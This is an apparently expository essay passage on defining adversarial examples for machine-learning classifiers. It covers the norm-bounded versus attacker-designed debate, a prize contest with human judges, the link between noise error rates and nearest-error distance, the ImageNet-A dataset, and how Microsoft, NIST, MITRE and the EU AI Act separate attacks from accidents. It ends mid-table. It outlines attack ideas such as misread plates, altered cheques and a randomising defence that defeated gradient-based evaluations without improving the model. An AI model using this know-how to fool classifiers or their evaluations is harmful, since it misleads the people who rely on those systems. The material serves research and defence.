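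Gilmer and colleagues conclude that self-driving cars need a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails, whether or not anyone is attacking. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary stop signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

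They apply the same reasoning to number plates and cheques. A driver could design a plate that a traffic camera's software misreads, but people may review the photographs, and a misread plate would guarantee a review. Simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat both the software and the reviewers. If a cheque is designed so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, a bank teller who glances at the image may notice, so ordinary forgery may work better.

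The comparison leaves out how long each attack lasts. The next driver or road crew will notice a fallen sign, while a subtle alteration might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack. Their argument is about effort and reliability, and it is strongest when the attacker needs to succeed only once.

The fallen sign is also a problem for Gilmer and colleagues' own definition. A classifier that reports no stop sign facing the road may be correct, but the cars are still in danger. They cite the sign as an example when they acknowledge that games about adversarial examples may miss something important about a system's security if attackers can reach their goal without causing a labelling error. Widening the definition from small changes to all attacker-designed inputs covers many more attacks, but it still excludes those that succeed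 when the model makes no error.

### Intent is not visible in the input

If the attacker's intent defines an adversarial example, a shopper's innocent photograph of an apple in a bag could be identical to Goodfellow's, yet only his would be adversarial. The model receives only the pixels, so it can't treat the two differently, and a developer who corrects the error on one also corrects it on the other. Nobody could sort a folder of such pictures into adversarial and ordinary ones without knowing where they came from.

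Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this. They write that errors found by adversaries are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. They also observe that, for many problems, a model with any errors on its test data must have adversarial examples if the attacker is powerful enough.

Gauthier, in a blog post that otherwise praises the paper, thinks the term begins to lose its meaning at this point. Gauthier argues that the observation is true if "adversarial example" just means an example the system gets wrong, but that it then becomes hard to tell a secure system from one that generalises well, meaning one that is accurate on new inputs. This objection does not quite fit the 2017 definition, which requires intent but not an error. Still, if attackers can submit anything, they can exploit every mistake the model makes, and defending against them means removing every mistake.

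Supporters of the attacker-designed definition can answer that intent becomes visible over time. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any method of making inputs that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, however hostile its inventor. The defender can learn that distribution, and so usually wins when the attacker moves first. If the method depends on the model, the inputs change whenever the defender retrains, leaving no fixed distribution to learn. Many early programs for detecting adversarial examples failed once attackers took the detector into account. Suppose a security camera's software labels people in bulky costumes as animals, whether they are party guests or burglars. After the developer fixes the error, the guests will keep wearing the same costumes, while the burglars will look for something else that works.

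This answer identifies a real difference, but it lies in how inputs are produced and isn't a property of any single picture. The difference also doesn't match the intent-based definition exactly. For example, a spammer who sends the same message to every filter and never adapts is hostile, yet the defender faces a fixed distribution.

### Content has no formula

Several of the action spaces are defined in terms that a computer can't check. Gilmer and colleagues admit that there is "no obvious function" to decide whether a change preserves content. Some of the best automatic measures of how similar two pictures are in content rely on deep neural networks, the kind of program whose robustness researchers want to measure.

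Gauthier suggests that the difficulty may be more fundamental. Suppose an observer O, outside the system, knows the task T and treats some inputs as equivalent for that task, such as all pictures of a certain person. A change δ to an input x preserves content if O treats x + δ as equivalent to x. To apply this rule to every possible picture, researchers would have to know how O sorts them all. That may be no easier than working out the mental representations O uses to do the task, in which case specifying the right attack is as hard as learning the right model. For example, a program that could always tell whether an altered picture still showed a panda would itself be a perfect panda classifier.

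How serious this problem is depends on the kind of content. Researchers can run altered malware to find out whether it still works. The problem is worse for images, where content is whatever a person recognises. Even for images, Gauthier's argument concerns a rule that settles every case in advance. Once an attacker has produced a picture, a few people can look at it and say what it shows, although this is slow.

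To avoid needing a human judge for every image, Gilmer and colleagues propose collecting several families of changes that people agree preserve content, training the model on some of them and testing it on the others. The held-out families stand in for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The resulting score covers only the families that the testers included, and Gilmer and colleagues don't expect the method to be a complete answer to an intelligent adversary.

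### Measuring robustness with a game

Even with perfect labels, the 2017 definition does not determine an error rate. Suppose spammers write 1,000 different messages to get past a filter and 10 succeed, so the filter's error rate is 1%. The next day they send one of those 10 messages 1,000 times, and the error rate is 100%. The filter is the same on both days, and every message was an adversarial example. Measuring the worst case doesn't help either, because an attacker who may submit anything needs to find only one message the filter misclassifies to succeed every time. So "95% accurate on adversarial examples" has no definite meaning until somebody states what the attackers can do.

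Goodfellow's solution is to define a game. Researchers have to specify what the defender can answer, what the attacker can submit, and what each outcome costs each side. This can be put in symbols. Write A for the attacker's action space, f for the model and y(x) for the correct answer to an input x. The attacker chooses

x in A that minimises c_A(f(x), y(x)),

and the defender then pays c_D(f(x), y(x)), where c_A and c_D are the two sides' costs. In the usual norm-bounded game, A is the ball around a labelled image, y(x) is the copied label, and the attacker's cost is the defender's with the sign reversed. Whatever one side loses, the other gains. Such a game is called minimax.

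Many attacks don't fit that pattern. If face recognition software at a secure building misidentifies an intruder as some other stranger, the defender has made an error, but the intruder is still outside. He gains only if the software identifies him as someone with access. Some errors also do the defender more harm than others. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through. Goodfellow would also consider games in which the defender may report a confidence level or decline to answer.

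Once researchers have fixed these rules and specified how the attacker's starting examples or attempts arise, they can calculate an error rate, but only for that game. The norm ball is one of many possible choices of A, so both sides of the dispute over the definition could use the same framework. It is still difficult to determine y(x), the correct answer for an input that the attacker has just invented.

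### A contest with human judges

In September 2018, a team from Google and OpenAI that included Goodfellow proposed getting those answers from people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules of a public contest with prizes for attackers and defenders. Defenders would submit a model that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive its code and trained parameters and try to find a clear picture of a bird that it labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. They could take photographs, render 3D scenes, combine pictures in editing software or use "any other technique" (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

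An appendix to the proposal estimates how small a part of all possible images the usual norm-bounded test covers. It considers images of 229 by 229 pixels, each with 256 possible values. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 16, about 32 values are available per pixel, or one eighth of the total. Over 52,441 pixels and 40,152 test images, the share is at most

40,152 × (1/8)^52,441,

or less than one in 10^47,000. (The paper prints one in 10^4,494, apparently an arithmetical slip.) The number is less telling than it looks. Nearly all possible images are random noise, which the contest would exclude as well, so the estimate does not show how many recognisable birds lie outside the norm balls.

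At least three people would judge each picture an attacker submitted. It counted only if all of them were certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. The object had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and it had to fill at least half the picture. Defenders could appeal to a review board. These rules avoid arguments about the correct label, but they also exclude many attacker-designed inputs. For example, they would have excluded a bird photographed behind a mesh, as Goodfellow's apple was when his family was unsure what it was.

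A model could abstain on any number of attack images. To rule out models that always abstained, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of clean images. One confident mistake was enough to break a defence. Every few weeks the review board would put a small prize on the most promising defences, and the first to survive for 90 days would win half of the total prize money. The contest would thus have measured how long a model withstood determined attackers, without needing an error rate. But a model might also survive because few skilled attackers tried to break it.

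Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: 1,000 images altered within an l-infinity ball, 100 within an l2 ball, and 1,000 rotated or shifted. They expected people to find defences that beat these attacks without solving the problem, and they built one to show how. It added random noise to each image and rounded the model's probabilities to 0 or 1. The l-infinity attack estimates gradients from small differences in the probabilities, which the rounding removed. The l2 attack moves along the boundary between the two classes, and the noise kept shifting that boundary. Both attacks failed completely, although the model was no better at recognising birds. Rotations and shifts were harder to defeat this way, because that attack tries them all. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports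 that public leaderboards for norm-bounded attacks later prohibited defences that rely on randomness or on steps without a usable gradient, because such defences are difficult to evaluate.

The project's web page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists each model's accuracy when it may abstain on a fifth of the images. An undefended classifier got every clean image right and 92.2% of the rotated and shifted ones, but only 1.6% of the l-infinity images and 4.0% of the l2 images. In January 2019 a defence by Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li reached at least 95% on all three attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted one that scored 100% on everything.

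The organisers then announced that they were checking this result and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the announcement to April 2020. There is no sign that the contest began. The listing *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the project's code. The perfect score therefore covers only three attacks, all known in advance and two of them confined to norm balls. The page records no defence tested against attackers who could submit any image of a bird or bicycle.

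## The case for treating them as ordinary errors on unfamiliar data

The contest's warm-up ended with a perfect score on three known attacks, but that didn't show how well the model would handle a new one. Similarly, a classifier can do well on its test data and badly on photographs from another source. Some researchers think these are the same problem. In their view, the model errs because the input is unlike its training data, not because the change is small or because an attacker intended the error. They see an adversarial example as an error of this kind, found by searching for the worst one.

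Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in 2019 that adversarial examples should be treated as ordinary errors on unfamiliar data. They were responding to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who had proposed that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people can't perceive. Gilmer and Hendrycks thought this was a special case of what researchers on train-test mismatch already accepted, that models fail on new data largely because they rely on superficial correlations in the training data. They wanted the field to stop fixating on small gradient-made changes and to build harder and more varied test sets.

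### Patterns that hold until the data change

Cows often stand in green pastures, so a classifier can learn to label a photograph "cow" when it contains grass. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to explain why ordinary test sets overstate how well a model performs. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so they also show cows on grass, and the shortcut gives the right answer.

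Other shortcuts are invisible to people. Any picture is a sum of low-frequency patterns, where brightness changes gradually across the image, and high-frequency patterns, where it changes from one pixel to the next. Gilmer and Hendrycks cite an experiment in which researchers trained and tested a model on pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after filtering out everything except very high frequencies. The filtered pictures look plain grey to a person, but the model classified 50% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

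The fine detail therefore carries real information about the label, and a model trained for accuracy will learn to use it. The model can then make errors when something disturbs that detail, such as a slightly blurred lens or an attacker who changes each pixel a little.

The idea that an attack is the worst case of distribution shift has an exact form. Let Q be a set of distributions that the model might meet in use. Its worst-case loss over that set is

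max over q in Q of E [ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from q.

Suppose Q contains every distribution obtained by moving each ordinary test image by at most ε. In the worst of these distributions, every image sits at the point in its norm ball where the loss is highest, so the expression becomes the expected worst-case loss that Carlini and colleagues use to define robustness. If Q instead contains distributions of foggy, blurred or oddly framed pictures, the same expression measures robustness to those. The norm ball is one of many choices of Q, and Gilmer and Hendrycks object that the field has studied it so much more than the others. One of their reasons is that adversarial training, which helps inside the ball, can make a model worse on foggy images.

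Ilyas and colleagues agreed with much of this. They accepted that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand, and they welcomed the high-frequency experiment as further support for their thesis. But they pointed out that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, rather than as a sign that models were using informative patterns. They also had a different aim, to align models with human perception. Small perturbations serve that aim by showing that a model depends on something people can't see.

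The two groups disagree less about the cause than about what to do next. One calls the patterns superficial and the other calls them useful, and the grey pictures fit both descriptions. Their different aims matter for testing, because a model could pass every test with fog, blur and strange camera angles while still relying on patterns that no person perceives. That might satisfy someone who only wants reliable answers, but not someone who wants the model to see as people do.

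### How close the nearest error should be

If adversarial examples are ordinary errors, how often a model fails for ordinary reasons should predict how close they are to clean images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made that prediction from error rates under random noise. They start from the error set E, the set of all inputs the model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly altered image falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image is more than ε away from the nearest point of E. Both depend on E and assume that the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged.

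For a linear model the connection between them is exact. The boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so E is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a plane. Take a clean image at distance d from that plane and add Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Noise that runs parallel to the plane makes no difference. Only the component pointing straight at the plane counts, and that component also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model errs if the component is larger than d, so its error rate in noise, μ, is

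μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a number from the standard bell curve is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever the error rate is below one half.

Ford and colleagues consider a case with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy images. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is σ√n = 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is. If an image had only three numbers, the typical noise would have length 0.17 and the nearest error would still be 0.23 away, which would not be surprising.

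The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Random noise spreads across 3,072 independent directions, and only one of them leads straight to the error. An attacker who knows that direction can put the whole perturbation into it.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks (trained normally, on noisy images and adversarially) and ImageNet networks trained normally and on noisy images. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images, and most were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away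 than the formula predicts. The search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. It also did not look beyond a distance of 1.

Single images follow the formula less closely. For one photograph of a panda, the network answered "miniature poodle" for 0.1% of copies with noise of σ = 0.08, so the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the indri side, so the boundary there is far from flat unless noise really produces that many indri errors. For a CIFAR-10 picture with an error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, the search found an error at 0.159, where the formula gives about 0.11. (The paper prints 0.081, which would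 fit an error rate of about 2%.) The formula therefore predicts the scale of the distances well, but any particular distance only roughly.

Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images, coloured by the class the network predicted. Many of the slices passed through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found by an attack. In several of these, both errors lay in one connected region, and the attacked image differed from the rest of the region only in being closer to the clean image. One slice contained an ordinary test photograph that the network had misclassified as an elephant. An attack on a different photograph, designed to change it a lot while keeping it looking similar, produced an image in the same "elephant" region. That image was even further from the attack's starting photograph than the misclassified test photograph was.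 In other slices, however, the random error and the attacked image lay in regions belonging to different classes.

They also found, without searching for it, a small change that greatly reduced accuracy. An ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of pictures correctly under heavy noise, but only 10% when the same noisy pictures were saved as compressed JPEG files. It classified one picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and as a submarine afterwards, although people find the two versions hard to tell apart. The network had been trained on one kind of noise, and compression altered that noise just enough to make it unfamiliar.

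### A limit that applies to every model

The half-space formula is exact only for flat boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error sets of any shape. It is related to an older theorem that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version, the probability that noise lands in the error set replaces the area, and a half-space replaces the circle. Of all error sets that noise hits with a given probability, a half-space leaves the other noisy images farthest from an error.

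In symbols, if noise lands in E with probability μ, then for any distance ε

P(a noisy image is within ε of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. So with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, regardless of the model or its training. To estimate the actual distances, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. All five networks were close to the limit. Moving errors much further from noisy images in networks like these would therefore require lowering their error rate in noise.

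This limit applies to noisy images, not to the clean photographs the noise is added to, which are where attacks usually start. Suppose a model is right about every image within 5.71 of a certain clean picture and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1 the noise is longer than 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is again 1%. The theorem allows such a model because a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, even though the clean picture is 5.71 from one. For clean images, the evidence is instead the measured match with the half-space formula. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit that connects the ordinary error rate to the average distance from the nearest error, but for a simple artificial dataset and not for photographs.

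One real network that breaks the pattern is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model for handwritten digits, which resists small changes better than an ordinary model but handles noise worse. It seems to treat each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its behaviour far from linear.

The exception matters because Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. Adding noise and counting the mistakes is easier than finding the worst point in a ball. Several published ImageNet defences that only disrupted attackers' gradients did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so this check would have exposed them early. But the digit model would also have failed the check, even though it was genuinely robust inside the ball. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to examine a defence more closely, but is not enough to show that the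 defence doesn't work.

Classifying noisy images accurately is also difficult. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. Robustness over large distances would require much higher accuracy in noise. A linear model with no errors within an l2 distance of 5 would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy image in 10¹⁵, even at σ = 0.6.

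### Photographs that nobody altered

The geometric argument still involves altering images. Hendrycks and colleagues instead collected unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong, and called the dataset ImageNet-A.

They began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any confusion would be a glaring mistake, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran ten different crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. If either version gave the right answer for any crop, or put more than 15% confidence in the correct class, they discarded the photograph. They also kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as cat for lynx. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then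 picked clear pictures of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network's filter and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and the students kept 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs.

The errors carried over to networks that had not been used in the filtering. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. The best model in the paper, a larger network of a different design, reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their students would get about 90%. Many of the mistakes are consistent with networks relying on superficial correlations, such as associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. In a series of video frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

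The filter removes every photograph that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly, so a low score like the 2% follows from the method for that kind of network and is not a measure of how common such photographs are. The dragonfly numbers give some idea of that frequency. About 11% of the photographs survived the filter, which was strict enough to discard many that the network would have misclassified from a single view.

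Scores have since risen a lot. The top entry on the archived leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-A* is 94.17%, from March 2022. It uses the method from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which trains many slightly different versions of a large pretrained network for the task and averages their parameters. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.6% without training on ImageNet's labels. Its model learned to match pictures with text from 5.4 billion examples, and it classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits best. Both scores are above the students' estimated 90%.

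Size and data account for much of the improvement. Bolya and colleagues' smallest model has about a twentieth of the largest one's image-processing parameters. It scores seven points lower on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 30 points lower on ImageNet-A. Models in *Chain-of-Models Pre-Training* (2026) that learned from 3 to 15 million pairs of pictures and text got between 7% and 26% of ImageNet-A right, though they also got at most 49% of ordinary photographs right. Training on a few thousand more hard photographs does not have the same effect. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still got less than 2% of the rest right. Training sets with billions of web pictures might also contain some of the test photographs, since those came from public sites.

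This history mostly supports the view that the models failed because the data was unfamiliar, since the failures became rare once models were trained on a much wider range of images. It fits less well with the claim that norm-bounded errors are the same problem. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 2% to over 90% in a few years, while the best CIFAR-10 model under norm-bounded attack is still at about 75%. Part of the difference is that ImageNet-A is a fixed set of images, whereas an attack searches for the weaknesses of each new model. Repeating the filtering with the 94% model in place of the ResNet-50 would produce a new set of photographs, all of which that model would get wrong.

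### Whether "adversarial" is the right word

Nobody altered the photographs, so most users of the norm-bounded definition would not call them adversarial examples. The attacker-designed definition fits better. Hendrycks and colleagues quote it and add that people may also choose real-world images adversarially. The photographers meant no harm, but the researchers selected their pictures because a network misclassified them. As with Goodfellow's apple, whether a picture counts as adversarial then depends on its history. In most of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues use the more exact phrase "adversarially filtered".

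*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) had already used "natural" in a different sense. It defines a natural adversarial image as one that a model gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. This is the reverse of the panda example, where the change causes the error. Such an image need not be difficult in any other way, and most of ImageNet-A might not meet this definition.

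The later meaning of "adversarial", which is little more than "hard for models", has prevailed. Bolya and colleagues list the dataset as "ImageNet Adversarial". *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that handle both pictures and text, describes its tests as "natural adversarial scenarios" and concludes that these models' image processing still needs to be more robust. This usage is no problem for someone who believes that all these errors are one phenomenon, but anyone planning a defence still has to ask whether a person is choosing the inputs.

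### Rare errors and directed searches

That question matters because two errors in the same region can differ greatly in how easy they are to come across. In the worked example, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. If random noise also has a typical length of 0.23, it can reach the error only when almost all of it points in one direction out of 3,072. The half-space formula puts the chance of that at Φ(−√3,072), or less than one in 10⁶⁶⁸. Random noise of that size will practically never cause the mistake, while an attacker who can compute the model's gradient can reach it in one step.

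Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran into this difficulty when they tried to measure how much of a norm ball consists of errors. They argue that the distance to the nearest error is a poor guide to how common errors are, and that random sampling would usually take far too many samples to find one. Their method therefore steers towards errors in stages, much as an attacker does. It draws random points, keeps the fraction that comes closest to causing an error, makes new variations of those and repeats until some points are errors. Multiplying the fractions together gives the probability of an error. If a tenth of the points are kept at each of 12 stages, for example, errors fill about one part in 10¹² of the ball.

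Ford and colleagues show that a model that often fails in noise almost certainly has errors close to clean images, so nobody should call it secure. But a model can be nearly perfect in noise and still have errors close to clean images. For example, a linear model that fails on one noisy image in a billion at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at a distance of 0.60, about a ninth of the typical length of the noise. This is one reason Goodfellow holds that the volume of a model's errors is not what matters for security.

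## The case for keeping accidental failures out of security analysis

Some researchers and officials want to handle accidental failures separately from attacks, even though a blurred photograph and one altered by an attacker can lead a model to the same error. They think security work begins with an adversary who deliberately tries to make the system fail. If a model errs because the weather or the camera has changed, and nobody intended the error, they consider it a problem for safety or reliability engineering.

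Older industries already divide their work this way. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, give the example of aviation, where safety covers technical standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them, while security covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors and requires different expertise and resources. Some research funding for machine learning follows the same division. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on adversaries from its programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded defences against attacks through its own programme.

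### What an adversary changes

Unlike attackers, accidents don't adapt to a defence, so a model's error rate on new foggy photographs is a fair forecast of how it will handle fog in use. Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two optimisation problems. To reduce accidents, developers choose the model's parameters θ to

minimise E [ L(θ, x, y) ],

where the average is over examples the model is likely to meet. To resist attacks, they choose θ to

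minimise the maximum of L(θ, x, y(x)) over all x in A,

where A is the attacker's action space and y(x) is the correct answer to x. A very rare failure hardly affects the average, but it can determine the maximum. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the trigger may be able to cause a one-in-a-million failure every time. If people use a model ten million times a day, such a fault causes about ten accidents a day, at unpredictable moments. The attacker needs ten attempts to cause ten failures and can choose when they happen.

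This argument concerns forecasting and measurement, so it is compatible with the view that both errors have the same cause inside the model. Qi and colleagues accept that the argument is limited, because rare events can still surprise people who forecast accidents from past data.

Accidental failures and attacks also call for different remedies. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking whether systems comply with European law, includes stress tests with unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and experiments in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether it recovers. Work on attacks starts with a threat model and often adds limits on who may submit inputs, how many they may submit and what they learn from the answers. MITRE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends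 making a model's output less detailed to give attackers less information, which does not help when fog obscures a camera's view.

But the two sets of remedies overlap. MITRE also suggests combining several models, and handing a decision to a person or a backup program when the model's confidence is abnormally high or low. Both could also catch accidental errors. Access limits also have a weakness, because many attackers are allowed to use the system. Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues (2019) list eleven kinds of attack in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* and judge that seven, including altered inputs, break no traditional rule about access or authorisation.

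Responsibility may also depend on whether someone intended the failure. According to Qi and colleagues, a US company that installed no safeguards could be liable if its model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this area of law is unsettled, partly because there is no agreed best practice against such attacks.

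Accidental failures can also be safer to disclose than attacks. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, safety techniques were often easier to share than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. The same concern applies to classifiers. A carmaker that announces that its cameras fail in low sun helps drivers take care, but publishing a pattern that unlocks other people's phones helps thieves until the manufacturer fixes the fault. However, *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) discusses a duty in EU law to report serious incidents to the authorities. That duty depends on the consequences, so an accident and an attack that do the same serious harm could both require a report.

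Excluding accidental failures also helps a security team set priorities. A classifier with 98% accuracy makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test images. If each mistake counts as a vulnerability, the team has 200 vulnerabilities and no reason to start with any particular one. Considering what an attacker would gain from each mistake lets the team rank them. A model that accepts a stranger's face once in a million attempts may need urgent security work if somebody can reproduce the error, even if it makes mistakes far less often than a model that confuses two breeds of terrier once in a hundred photographs, which may need no security work at all.

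*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) presents a method for showing that autonomous systems are safe. It divides a lack of robustness into weakness against malicious attacks and weakness against natural variation, such as sensor noise. A team may explicitly argue that attacks are not relevant to its system if experts in safety, AI and the application approve the argument, but it must still deal with sensor noise. The argument can become outdated if the system is later used to protect something worth stealing.

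### How official texts draw the line

Siva Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, divide failures into intentional ones, caused by an active adversary, and unintentional ones. The unintentional group includes distributional shift, "common corruption" such as noise or tilting, and "natural adversarial examples", unaltered inputs found by searching for the model's mistakes, such as the photographs in ImageNet-A. They list the attacks as threats to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional concerns of computer security, and every unintentional failure as a threat to the "safety of the system".

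Microsoft announced in *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* that it had built its guides to modelling threats and ranking reported flaws on this taxonomy. The taxonomy awkwardly defines an unintentional failure as one that is "formally correct" but unsafe. That fits a robot that moves a box as instructed and knocks over a vase on the way, but not a model that mistakes a dragonfly for something else, since the model's answer is incorrect. The common feature of the unintentional failures is that none involves an attacker.

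The taxonomy's intentional group contains two relevant definitions. In a "perturbation attack", the attacker "stealthily modifies" an input to get the desired response. An adversarial example is an input that a malicious party sends with the sole aim of misleading the system. The taxonomy applies this second definition to physical objects, such as glasses that defeat face recognition, and does not require the change to be small.

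The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) excludes accidental failures from its taxonomy of attacks at the outset. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but leaves them out. It lists evasion among the attacks on a system's integrity. SecurityWeek, reporting on an earlier edition, described evasion as altering an input to change the system's response, and mentioned confusing lane markings that could mislead a self-driving car. NIST's definition of evasion therefore requires an attacker but covers more than faint changes to pixels.

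MITRE, a US non-profit, describes CWE-1039 in a way that brings accidents closer to security. The entry covers products that recognise images, sound or other complex inputs and don't properly handle inputs "modified or constructed" in a way that causes a wrong result. This description mentions neither an attacker nor a size limit, although the title refers to "adversarial input perturbations". In the longer explanation, MITRE assumes attackers but also writes that when classifications control security-critical decisions, "any mistake in classification can introduce a vulnerability", and names too little training data as one cause.

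The condition about security-critical decisions excludes most errors, even though the phrase about "any mistake", read alone, seems to make all of them security matters. Two flaws recorded under this heading illustrate the condition, since in both the attacker gains something by being misrecognised. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a medium-severity flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that let an attacker at the machine pass as somebody else. GCVE's *CWE-1039* includes a flaw in Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, that could let a remote attacker get past an organisation's rules.

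### Two paragraphs of European law

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, those that could significantly affect safety or fundamental rights. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists two of the article's paragraphs as separate duties. Paragraph 4 covers resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", and paragraph 5 covers attacks, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The Act uses "adversarial examples" as a name for such inputs, so it defines the term by the attacker's intent and sets no limit on the size of a change.

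Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives the earlier date of 2 August 2027 for one group of high-risk systems.

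Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the two paragraphs as placing unintentional causes under robustness and intentional ones under cybersecurity. They object that the AI Act "artificially splits" a concept from the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that nobody intended. An accident that disrupts a system can therefore be a cybersecurity matter under the Cybersecurity Act but a robustness matter under the AI Act.

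They also find the term "model flaws" in paragraph 5 unclear. The other items on the list are things an attacker does, but a flaw is a property of the model and can cause errors without an attacker. If the term includes every exploitable weakness, paragraph 5 repeats much of what paragraph 4 seems to cover. If it includes only flaws that somebody is exploiting, it adds little to the rest of the list.

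The division also leaves a gap for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Nolte and colleagues find that the Act sets no robustness duty for these models. It does require cybersecurity for the most powerful ones, so their providers must prepare for attackers but have no matching duty for accidental failures.

The table compares what each text requires.

| Text and term | Intent required? | Small change required? |
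|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, perturbation attack | Yes | Stealthy change, with no numerical limit |
| Microsoft, physical adversarial example | Yes | No |
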